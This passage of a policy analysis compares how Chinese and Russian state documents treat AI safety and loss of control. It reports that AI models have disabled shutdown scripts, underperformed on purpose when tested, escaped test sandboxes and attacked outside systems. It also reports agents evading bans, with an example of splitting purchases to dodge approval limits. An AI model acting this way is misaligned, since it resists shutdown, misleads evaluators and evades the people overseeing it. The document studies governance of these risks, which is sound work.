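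Recent statements prioritize using AI over inventing it. In June 2026 Grigorenko told Vesti that the government's main task was to move from discussing AI to introducing it and, most importantly, using it, including in industrial processes, and that the world is now competing over adoption.

Officials reject the idea that this makes Russia a follower. They point out that Russia is one of the few countries to develop its own foundation models, and in 2024 Chernyshenko spoke of remaining one of the leaders. The first claim is true, but a country can develop its own models and still be well behind the best producers.

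Putin's argument of November 2026 is more interesting because it changes what it means to lead in AI. If the newest models do not guarantee superiority, as he argues, a country with slightly older ones could still get ahead by reorganising its factories and offices around them. This is partly plausible, since a steelworks gains nothing from a good model that its managers ignore. If the government publishes the results for the 170 indicators in its plan for 2027 to 2030, they would provide a test of the argument.

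But Russia would still need chips and electricity, which are in short supply, to lead in using AI. An agent that replaces a missing clerk runs on a server every working day, so mass adoption needs both long after the model is trained. Requiring companies to use Russian models also narrows their choice and could leave them with weaker tools than their foreign competitors have.

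## Safety and loss of control in Chinese state documents

China and Russia both want AI agents to do much more of their countries' work by 2030, so it matters how their planners have prepared for agents that misbehave. China's Five-Year Plan calls for a risk management system but doesn't mention loss of control in its passages on AI. A lower-level, non-binding framework, which experts wrote under the country's main AI regulator, describes models that refuse to shut down and deceive their testers.

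### A risk system with three named harms

Most of the 15th Five-Year Plan's safety content is in one section of chapter 14. It calls for "a full-lifecycle AI risk management system", presumably covering an AI system from design to retirement. It also calls for a framework of "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", in EUCLERA's translation. If a group of hospitals used AI to read X-rays, monitoring could mean checking the AI's results against doctors' findings. An early warning would alert every hospital when errors began to rise, and the emergency response would be to switch the AI off and have doctors read the X-rays instead.

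The section also promises to strengthen existing controls, including security assessments and the registration of algorithms. Officials are to manage uses of technology in tiers, presumably with stricter rules for riskier uses, and to explore how developers, operators and users should share liability.

None of these sentences assigns the work to a ministry, sets a date or allocates money. Only one names specific harms: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. All three usually involve people misusing data or AI rather than a system escaping control.

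Concordia AI found no other concrete examples of safety risks in the plan. The AI+ box contains nothing on loss of control either. One of the plan's core principles is that officials should prepare better for "worst-case scenarios", but this applies to the economy and society in general.

Chapter 13 also calls for using AI in "security governance", including early warning, command and real-time response, so a city could end up relying on AI to detect an emergency that another AI system had caused.

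The 14th plan referred only briefly to "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". Because *anquan* is so broad, this could have meant security products as easily as ways of keeping AI under control. It also called for inventions rather than supervision, whereas the 15th plan calls for institutions, a substantial change. Concordia AI considers general mechanisms a sensible choice for a document that has to stay relevant for five years, but AI systems that people can't stop are at least as likely as deepfakes to remain a problem until 2030.

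### From a Politburo session to the plan

The plan's wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response closely follows what Xi Jinping said in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, one of the Party's top leadership bodies. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that session, warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer that AI which repeatedly improves itself could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The Politburo therefore took advice from someone who considers the danger real, though his warning in Shanghai doesn't show what he told its members.

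Ding Xuexiang, China's top science and technology official, had also raised the subject in Davos early that year. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. The comparison presents safety as a condition for speed, which suits a government that wants rapid adoption.

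Explicit references to loss of control came later. Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the 2026 conference, notes that Xi had issued a warning that January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. State media then referred to loss of control of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. In June, Premier Li Qiang spoke of humanity "losing control" if governments delay regulation. The source for Li's remark is an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), so the exact wording is uncertain.

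In July, Xi told the Shanghai conference that it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, a US institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

The legislature adopted the plan in March, before that speech, so timing may explain part of the omission. But the state's own experts had already described loss of control in the regulator's September 2024 framework, and the plan still left it out while including Xi's list of institutions.

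Xi's July speech may still change what the plan's sentence means in practice. Xi called for much the same system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the plan, but added laws, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Officials who turn the plan's sentence into programmes can cite the speech to justify spending on loss of control.

### What officials and delegates said in March 2026

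At the legislative session that adopted the plan, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, made the clearest official statement on human control. Li called safety a point to "especially emphasize" and said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". Given this wording, Li almost certainly meant control by humans, not independence from foreign suppliers. Li's ministry leads the programme for AI in manufacturing, so it could make human control a condition for support. But Li was speaking at a press conference, and Concordia AI's account mentions no such condition.

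The written reports were more cautious. The National Development and Reform Commission called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier it had referred only to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. The government's annual work report called for "improving AI governance", a subject no earlier work report had mentioned. Justice minister He Rong promised to speed up legislation, but the legislature's Standing Committee promised only "legislative research", in almost the same words as the year before.

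Some of the bluntest warnings came from delegates to the legislature and to the advisory body that meets alongside it. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, said that as AI gained "superhuman" capabilities and permissions, it could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Zong Qiang of China Telecom said that malicious code and faked voices were pushing fraud success rates close to 100%. All three wanted more use of AI in cyber defence. At least two of them lead companies that sell it, so their speeches are weak evidence of what the state fears, though they may be right about the danger.

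Former industry minister Miao Wei called in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, for several departments to run a joint system for AI emergencies, with regular drills. Drills would show whether anyone in a ministry or a power company knows how to turn off a failing AI system, and who has the authority to order it.

### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to promote consensus and coordinated work on AI safety, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a European standards project's copy of the official English text. TC260 has published a new version each September since. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, guides the work. The CAC's data and technology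 centre helped write the third version, along with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Version | How it describes loss of control | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a framework |
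| 2.0, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A principle on preventing loss of control; five levels of risk |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Some existing models have refused to shut down, misled testers or broken into outside systems | Separate sections on agents and robots; concern about self-improving AI |

The wording of the first two versions comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the five levels run from low to "extremely serious" and depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

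TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as already visible in current models. A box in the document cites industry reports of models that, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. It also cites models that detected they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of an isolated environment into real external systems to raise their test scores. The last case may refer to a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model repository Hugging Face then analysed.

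According to the document, such behaviour raises new doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests are valid. The preface adds that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed human foresight and control. One of the five principles, titled in English "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, now with the stated aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. The introduction to the principles also calls for research into agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks.

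In that same introduction, Framework 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". Its list of safety risks also includes models that produce illegal information, and countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips. It describes censorship, supply chains and loss of control separately, which removes much of the usual doubt about what *anquan* means.

Companies are to build safety into every stage, from design and development to operation and withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a Chinese state radio site. This adds some detail to the plan's phrase "full-lifecycle". Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described three layers of checks: a company assesses itself, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks.

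Companies do not have to follow the framework. In a state television interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies' conduct, and expected companies that follow it to gain their customers' trust. Sheehan and Singer also described version 2.0 as non-binding, but as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy.

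The checks are also incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Without such testing, regulators have little evidence of whether models meet their standards.

### What binds a developer

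The documents with more legal force mostly deal with other dangers, or with AI risk in general.

| Instrument | Risk it names | What it asks for | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | AI safety in general | No new duties for companies | No new enforcement role |
| TC260's emergency guide, 2025 | AI emergencies; advanced AI only briefly | Procedures for responding | Organisations that adopt it |
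| AI companion rules, in force since July 2026 | Overreliance and addiction, among others | Security assessments, alerts, an easy exit | The CAC and four other agencies |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control", among others | Ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour | The CAC and other agencies |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, autumn 2026 | Harm that AI causes | More care where AI is more autonomous | Courts, after the harm |

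The legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. *AI Safety in China* found no new legal requirements in it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* agrees that the clause sets no detailed duties, but argues that it gives later AI rules a statutory basis. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft of a general AI law. Academics have written their own drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk work, so permission could be refused before a system is built.

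Among regulators' instructions, the May 2026 agent guidelines come closest to covering loss of control. They tell developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they leave final authority over an agent's decisions with the user. People need these abilities to correct or stop an AI system. The phrase "operational loss of control" is less clear, because it could also describe an agent that crashes or gets stuck in a loop. The guidelines also don't seem to specify how a developer should prove that blocking works. An agent that has learned to avoid interruption might pass an ordinary test and still ignore the user's decision when it matters.

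The rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, are far more precise. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, with stronger protection for children than in the draft, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. According to a University of Cologne blog, a provider must alert users who have been on the service for more than two hours and warn those who seem to be becoming addicted. It must also pass a security assessment covering eight areas when it launches the service, makes major technical changes, or reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

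Chinese regulators can therefore set exact thresholds for an AI risk when they choose to. A similar rule for loss of control might require an assessment whenever an agent can spend money or change its own code. Regulators may be waiting to write one because loss of control is harder to observe than emotional dependence, or because industrial agents matter more to the economy than companion apps. The second reason would be more worrying because it would still apply once the technical problem became clearer.

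The court opinion relies instead on liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a person harmed by generative AI software must also prove that the provider was at fault. The official commentary says that greater autonomy increases the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, and that courts are to be stricter still with robots. If an agent deletes a customer's accounts, its developer will therefore find it harder to blame the customer for not watching it. This gives companies a financial reason to keep agents under control, but only to prevent harms that someone could sue over afterwards.

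### Is the concern sincere?

MIRI's memo presents statements by Chinese leaders as signs of a real desire to coordinate on AI's dangers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Safety used to come last in leaders' remarks on AI, if it came up at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place in July 2026. Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models now being close to the best in the world. While they lagged behind, officials could treat the safety of foundation models as a distant problem.

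People close to the regulator also support this view. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called version 2.0 of the framework a "major leap" because its aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang made the argument on the CAC's website and listed humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect. A report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, also described risks to human survival and of loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, according to *AI Safety in China*.

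Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* is much more sceptical. It says that the authorities remain concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content, and that leading Chinese AI companies treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. It says proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain support. Sheehan and Singer, who take the growing concern seriously, also refer to the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

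Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders and foreign safety researchers mean the same thing by human control. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, seemed to define human control as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A government could pursue that aim by requiring an official to sign every decision, without funding research into whether a model will stop when instructed to.

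*Anquan* can refer to threats other than loss of control. In an essay on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security, citing the worry that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Even specialists sometimes have to guess whether a text refers to loss of control. In 2025, *AI Safety in China* described another essay as suggesting such concern because it repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", whose last word is ambiguous.

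Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American company Anthropic's proposal for coordinated restraint as "fearmongering" in September 2026. This reaction is better evidence of distrust than of indifference to loss of control, since officials can fear loss of control and still suspect that a rival's proposal would preserve the rival's lead.

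Both camps mostly cite measures that would serve either safety or censorship. Algorithm registration, for example, helps a regulator find both dangerous models and models that discuss forbidden history. A measure that is useless for censorship, such as checking whether a model disables its own shutdown script, would be a better test. Framework 3.0 describes this behaviour, which is strong evidence that some of the regulator's experts are concerned about loss of control itself. It is much weaker evidence that the ministers who would have to delay a profitable product share that concern.

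China's way of regulating may not suit this danger. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in DigiChina's collection on the Five-Year Plan, describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology grow and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. This can work well for companion apps, because the first complaints arrive while the harm is still limited, but it is a poor method if the first serious loss of control can't be reversed. Its success would depend on officials treating small incidents as triggers, such as one in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolation of a British government test environment.

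### Money, tests, companies and enforcement

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models, in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that universities host most of the research groups and that there are no figures for how much money goes specifically to this work. The plan's chapter on AI governance gives none either. The growth in papers shows that more researchers are interested, but not that the state has decided to fund their work.

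State bodies have begun to build tests for loss of control. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a second version of its AI safety benchmark. According to *AI Safety in China*, the new version added tests for deception, self-awareness and loss of control to the existing tests for content and resistance to attack. In July, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on another state-led benchmark, which addresses more familiar problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

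The May guidelines and Framework 3.0 don't seem to set a minimum score that a model must reach on loss-of-control benchmarks before release. Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models as modest. Schaefer expects them to become stricter after Xi's speech, most likely through more testing of capabilities before release and tighter limits on what developers may publish.

Company practice changed during 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier survey by a US evaluator, listed twelve developers that had published policies for handling severe risks, none from mainland China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The article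 appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

Ma also writes that MiniMax found its new M4 model could escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. In response, MiniMax strengthened its internal defences and removed some capabilities from the public version, which it will offer only to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. Restricting access mainly protects against misuse by outsiders, but stronger internal defences also help if the model itself is the source of an attack, which is probably how a loss of control would begin.

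Restrictions matter more in China because many leading models there are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter them. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from such models and that developers can't repair every copy. Xi nevertheless reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in July. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They also report that in Concordia AI's own tests in early 2026, models' safeguards against misuse improved but their safety against loss of control stagnated.

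The gap is widest in enforcement. Since 2016, Chinese authorities have run repeated "Qinglang" campaigns against online misinformation, abuse and other content they disapprove of, as Mei Danowski of the research firm Natto Thoughts notes in DigiChina's collection on the plan. There appears to be no comparable campaign against poorly controlled AI agents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders will not take Li Qiang's speeches seriously while Chinese companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. DeepSeek's policy weakens that comparison, but a company can withdraw its policy whenever a competitor gets ahead. The article suggests a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models.

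## Safety and loss of control in Russian state documents

Russia's most explicit description of loss of control is in a voluntary ethics code from 2021, which recommends that developers work together to prevent threats from strong AI. China's is also in a voluntary framework. The Russian documents with more legal force deal mainly with other dangers, above all dependence on foreign technology. In November 2026, however, President Putin said publicly that AI agents were trying to get around bans.

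### Strong AI as a goal with side effects

Point 19 of the National AI Strategy sets out principles that officials must follow when carrying it out. In the 2019 text, the principle of *bezopasnost* has two parts. The first rules out deliberately using AI to harm people or organisations. The second calls for preventing and minimising the risk of negative consequences from AI. This could cover both a wrong diagnosis and a system that nobody can stop, but the text mentions neither.

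*AI regulation in Russia* (2024), an overview by the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky, stresses that the strategy's principles are mandatory. This means little in practice, because the strategy sets no responsible ministry, deadline, budget or indicator for the principle of *bezopasnost* (safety or security), although it set a 2024 deadline for Russian microprocessors.

Kaspersky's overview lists both "safety" and "security" among the principles, whereas the 2019 text had only one of them. The overview appeared four months after the 2024 amendment, which probably added the second principle to cover the protection of AI systems themselves.

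The strategy treats strong AI mainly as a goal of basic research. The 2019 text also warns that achieving it could have negative consequences because of the social and technological changes that accompany AI's development. The expected harm comes from changes in society, such as machines replacing a town's main employer, and the text doesn't describe a machine acting against its operators' intentions.

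The 2024 amendment defines strong AI as able to adapt to changing conditions without human participation, so autonomy is part of what Russian researchers are trying to achieve. Under the amendment's principle on responsibility, people may not delegate moral choices to AI systems, including decisions that could affect someone's life or health, and a person or organisation is always responsible for the consequences.

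This is the strategy's strongest statement on the role of people, but being responsible for a system is different from being able to stop it. If an AI system that sets drug doses failed to apply a nurse's correction, the patient would receive the wrong dose even though the hospital or the developer would be held responsible.

The 2021 National Security Strategy mentions AI as one of many advanced technologies for Russia to develop, and as a means of improving information security. The threats in its section on information come largely from foreign intelligence services, foreign technology companies and foreign equipment in Russian networks. The document predates ChatGPT, but its view that a hostile outsider is usually behind a threat is still common in Russian statements about AI.

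### Human control "as far as possible"

The government's concept for regulating AI and robotics, approved in August 2020 for the period to 2024, lists ethical norms for future rules to follow. Under these norms, human welfare and safety should come before other aims, and the state should, as a general rule, restrict systems that can deliberately harm people on their own initiative. AI should also be under human control, but only as far as the system's required autonomy allows.

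The norm about a machine's "own initiative" is notable because it covers harm that no criminal or foreign agent has caused. But the qualification about autonomy greatly weakens the norm on control, because the norm then requires the least control over the systems that may be hardest to stop. For example, a mining company that orders trucks that can drive all night unsupervised has chosen a high degree of autonomy, so the concept would call for correspondingly little human control.

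The concept also prioritized developing the technology and reserved restrictions for uses with a high risk of harm. Kaspersky described Russian policy similarly in 2024 and contrasted it with the European Union's law, which sorts AI systems into strict risk groups.

Large Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, signed the AI ethics code in October 2021. The code covers only civilian AI and recommends human supervision of every AI system, to a degree that depends on the system's purpose. Where reasonably practicable, people should be able to cancel or prevent an AI system's socially or legally significant decisions. A person or organisation must always answer for the consequences, a principle that the strategy adopted in 2024.

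One clause of the code, on AI that repeatedly improves itself, recommends that developers cooperate to identify ways of creating strong AI and to prevent the threats it may pose. It adds that the use of strong AI should be under state control. The code was written a year before ChatGPT was released, and almost five years before China's TC260 warned that AI was showing signs of improving itself.

"State control" could mean that companies need a licence to use strong AI, or that only government agencies may have it. Neither would guarantee that anyone could switch the AI off. The clause also doesn't specify how a company should recognise that its model has begun to improve itself, or whom to tell.

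Kaspersky notes that the code is only a set of recommendations. A commission oversees it, assesses the risks and social effects of AI systems, and collects examples of good practice.

### What engineers have to check

Russia's technical standards address faulty AI systems more directly than its strategies do. By June 2024, according to Kaspersky, Russia had introduced more than 100 national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare, transport and agriculture. A technical committee of 68 organisations writes them. Some cover risk management, trust in AI systems and the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well a network performs on unusual or distorted inputs.

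The most relevant document is a preliminary standard from 2023 on functional safety, which follows an international technical report and applies to critical infrastructure. Functional safety is about whether protective equipment works when something else fails. In a chemical plant, for example, a simple device separate from the AI might close a valve whenever the pressure rises too high, regardless of the AI's output.

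This is a sound way to keep control of an AI system that runs one machine. It is less suited to an agent with access to a company's email, bank account and servers, because the engineers would have to know in advance which connection to cut. An agent that tried to avoid interruption could also use a connection they had not thought of.

Russia also allows companies to test technologies such as autonomous vehicles under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. A 2024 amendment to the law on these trials requires participants to insure against harm caused by their AI and provides for a commission to investigate how the harm occurred. So Russian lawmakers have considered unintended AI failures, although these measures apply mainly after harm has occurred.

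### A law that checks models' values

Putin signed the State Duma's framework law on AI on 26 July 2026. Vesti quotes its opening clause, which limits the law to the development, introduction and use of large foundation models.

The law is much narrower than the original proposal. An earlier draft had official categories for sovereign, national and trusted models. The government dropped parts of the draft in May after businesses objected. ServerNews (2026) reported that by 22 June it had cut the bill to 13 pages and 13 articles. According to the same report, the bill covered only models with more than 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Izvestia (2026) reported the same day that the rules would concern language models in the state sector and would not ban foreign ones.

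A threshold of 1 billion parameters is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 passed it in 2019. It includes models far too weak to escape anyone's control, so it can't be used to identify dangerous ones.

According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the signed law has two categories. A sovereign model may contain only Russian components, while a national model may also use open foreign ones. This partly settles whether a company can adapt a foreign model and still get official status, because it can apply for the national category. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian cybersecurity site, judged from the June bill that Sberbank would fit the sovereign category and Yandex the national one.

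Both kinds of model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". A July article on the programmers' site Linux.org.ru (2026) describes this requirement, set out in article 6, as the law's most unusual provision. To obtain either status, a model must go through a procedure to confirm that it complies.

If a ministry wanted an agent to answer citizens' letters and pay benefits, examiners could test the underlying model by asking it about marriage, drugs or the Second World War. The model might pass easily but, once connected to the payment system, carry on after an operator told it to stop. Press accounts of the law mention no test of whether a system stops when told to.

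The procedure could nevertheless become useful for safety. Parliament left most details to government rules to save time, according to the Duma's chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin. Once developers have to submit their models for examination, officials could probably add, without a new law, a test of whether a model stops when ordered to.

The law's aims also suggest its drafters' main priorities. The radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) lists these aims as faster development and adoption of large models, technological independence, the "security of the person and society", better government and an innovative economy. The main principles, according to the technology publisher Open Systems (2026), include technological independence, human rights and respect for traditional values. Neither account singles out the danger of an uncontrolled AI system, though "security of the person" could include protection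 from one.

Interfax (2026) reports that the bill lets the government decide where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Most of the law was due to take effect on 1 September 2026 and the rest on 1 March 2027. According to Linux.org.ru, organisations already using other models in such places may continue until 1 September 2032. The transition of about six years suggests that lawmakers either don't consider dependence on foreign models an emergency or doubt there will soon be enough good Russian replacements.

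On 27 November 2026 Vedomosti reported that the digital ministry, working with IT industry specialists, had drafted a package of documents on regulating and developing large foundation models. These documents are the most likely place for a binding requirement on human control to appear.

| Document | Legal force | Human control and responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics code, 2021 | Voluntary | Supervision of all systems; cooperation against threats from strong AI |
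| Regulation concept, 2020 | Guidance for future rules, to 2024 | Control as far as the required autonomy allows |
| National AI Strategy, as amended in 2024 | Presidential decree | No delegation of moral choices; a person or organisation is responsible |
| AI law, 2026 | Federal law | Compliance with law and traditional values; no reported test of whether people can stop a model |

Russia's voluntary code is the most explicit of its documents about strong AI, and the law appears to be the least explicit. China's documents follow a similar pattern, but TC260 updates its framework every year, while Russia's clause on strong AI dates from 2021.

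### What Putin warned about in November 2026

Putin's speech at the AI Journey conference on 26 November covered a wider range of AI risks than the law does. Together, reports by Kommersant, Vesti and Life.ru describe six kinds of risk.

| Type of risk | Putin's warning | Response he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign dependence | Outsiders could press a button and stop everything, or secretly use software for their own ends | Sovereign Russian models |
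| Foreign values | A model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people | More digitised Russian material for training |
| Cyberattack | Specialists call October 2026 "black October" because AI-assisted attacks rose sharply | Protection for the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business |
| Misuse | AI multiplies the effect of malicious acts | The same protection, in general terms |
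| Error | AI also multiplies the effect of human mistakes | None reported |
| Loss of control | Agents are becoming more cunning and try to get around bans | Limits on what agents may do without a person |

Foreign dependence and foreign values clearly dominate. They are the only two of the six with their own categories and checks in the new law, and the state is also paying for Russian models. Kommersant quotes Putin recalling a recent case in which Russia's foreign "partners" simply left and put companies in a difficult position.

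The news site Lenta.ru (2026) headlined a report "Putin warned of risks connected with artificial intelligence", but the report described only one risk from the speech, the foreign button, and did not mention agents that evade bans.

Even Putin's remarks about controlling AI were partly about whether Russia or foreigners control it. RT's Russian service, under a headline about control, reported him as saying that Russia must itself set requirements for the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its foundation models. Requirements for "behaviour" could include obeying an order to stop, but Putin emphasised who sets the requirements, and Russia could set its own without including that one.

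Error received the least attention. According to Vesti, Putin added that AI's access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. This applies to careless employees as much as to hostile ones. The magazine Profile (2026) reported a related warning about "shadow" use of AI at work, which presumably means staff using tools their employers haven't approved.

Putin's remarks on AI agents come closer to describing loss of control than any other top-level Russian statement. He said that Russia should determine the steps that agents "cannot carry out without human control and participation". He then said that agents were becoming smarter and more cunning and that they "try to get around certain bans".

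The second remark exposes a weakness in the first. A rule might forbid an AI purchasing agent to sign a contract worth more than a million roubles without a manager's approval. To finish its task quickly, the agent could split the purchase into several smaller contracts. Preventing this requires technical barriers and tests of how the agent behaves when a ban blocks its task, as well as a list of forbidden steps. Putin told his audience to keep the problem in mind, but the reports mention no institution that would work on it.

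The Russian word *kontrol* leaves some doubt about what is meant, because it often means checking or inspection, whereas the English "control" suggests the power to direct something. A manager who reviews an agent's contracts every evening exercises *kontrol* but may be too late to stop a payment. The word "participation" makes Putin's sentence stronger because it suggests that a person takes part in the step itself.

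In the same speech, Life.ru reported, Putin also proposed developing ways to conclude and carry out transactions using AI. The two proposals are compatible if officials set the limits before companies let agents spend money. But officials have had more practice promoting AI adoption than restricting it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the newspaper of Russia's parliament, also quoted Putin as saying that the state should build effective protection without "excessive bans" or attempts to block technologies.

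Most Russians seem to favour human control. Lenta.ru cited a survey in which 80% of respondents thought AI should help people in important matters such as medicine or finance without making decisions for them. Another 13% would leave simple tasks to AI and complex ones to people.

The speech is not binding, but Putin ordered the national plan for introducing AI less than two months after the previous year's conference. A similar order in early 2027 on the limits of agents' powers, with a responsible ministry and a deadline, would give his warning far more force.

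### Russian researchers who discuss losing control

Some Russian researchers have worked on this problem for years. Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, wrote *Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence* (2018) with the American researcher David Denkenberger. They sorted several dozen catastrophe scenarios by how capable the AI is at the time. A catastrophe could occur before an AI begins to improve itself, while it is improving itself and trying to escape confinement, or after it has gained power and begun pursuing flawed goals. They concluded that no single safety measure would work at every stage.

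In *Universal empathy and ethical bias for artificial general intelligence* (2014), Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov linked loss of control to a technical problem, that an agent that maximises a reward may do so in ways its designers never wanted. They proposed an agent that uses rewards only at the start, then learns what people value by observing them. They tested the idea in a very simple simulated environment, so it was far from a method for controlling a modern language model.

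This work shows that the idea was available in Russia well before the current strategy, but not that officials used it. The ethics code's clause on self-improvement is the best evidence that such ideas reached people close to policy. Alarm also came from outside science. On the day of Putin's speech, a headline in RBC (2026), a business news outlet, reported that Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in AI's development.

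### Too far behind, or looking for enemies?

Loss of control may have a small place in Russian documents because Russia's models lag behind the best American and Chinese ones. A government whose main problem is getting enough chips may see loss of control as a problem for other countries. Xiaomeng Lu's account of China supports this explanation, because she links Chinese leaders' growing attention to safety to the progress of Chinese models. Putin's remark about cunning agents would also fit, since he made it in a speech in which he said AI had reached a new level of autonomy.

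But Russia could lose control of a powerful model without having built it. Russian companies can download powerful foreign models, and the new law lets them use open foreign components in national models. An agent built this way could misbehave in a Russian bank as easily as in a Chinese one. The timing doesn't fit the explanation well either. The ethics code warned of strong AI in 2021, when it was a more distant prospect, yet the 2026 law appears to leave it out.

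A second explanation is that Russia's security agencies look for hostile people more readily than for faulty systems. The membership of an AI security research consortium that the digital ministry supported in May 2024 suggests this. Kaspersky names three members: the National Technology Center for Digital Cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming. Two specialise in keeping secrets from adversaries. They should be good at finding a back door that somebody hid in a model, but a model that learned in training to evade a ban is a different problem because nobody planted the behaviour.

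The FSB's director also sits on the presidential commission that analyses AI's threats. Most of the warnings in Putin's speech involved an opponent: the foreigner with the button, the supplier of foreign values, or the hacker.

This explanation also has limits. Russian officials can plan for dangers that no enemy causes, at least with technologies that engineers have long experience with. Russia's lists of critical technologies covered the safe handling of radioactive waste, and its AI standards deal with equipment that fails by accident.

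The habit of looking for enemies better explains why Russian documents give so much space to foreign dependence and foreign values. Russia's distance from the frontier probably explains why few people have pressed officials to add loss of control to them. Commercial interests may also play a part, since the companies that build Russian models help write the rules for them and have little reason to ask for tests that could delay their products.

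The two main explanations lead to different expectations. If distance is the main reason, concern should grow as Russian companies give more work to capable agents and see them misbehave. If the security agencies' outlook matters more, officials may respond to such an incident by looking for a saboteur or foreign supplier to blame, even when the agent misbehaved because of how it learned to do its job.

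## Military planning and human control of weapons

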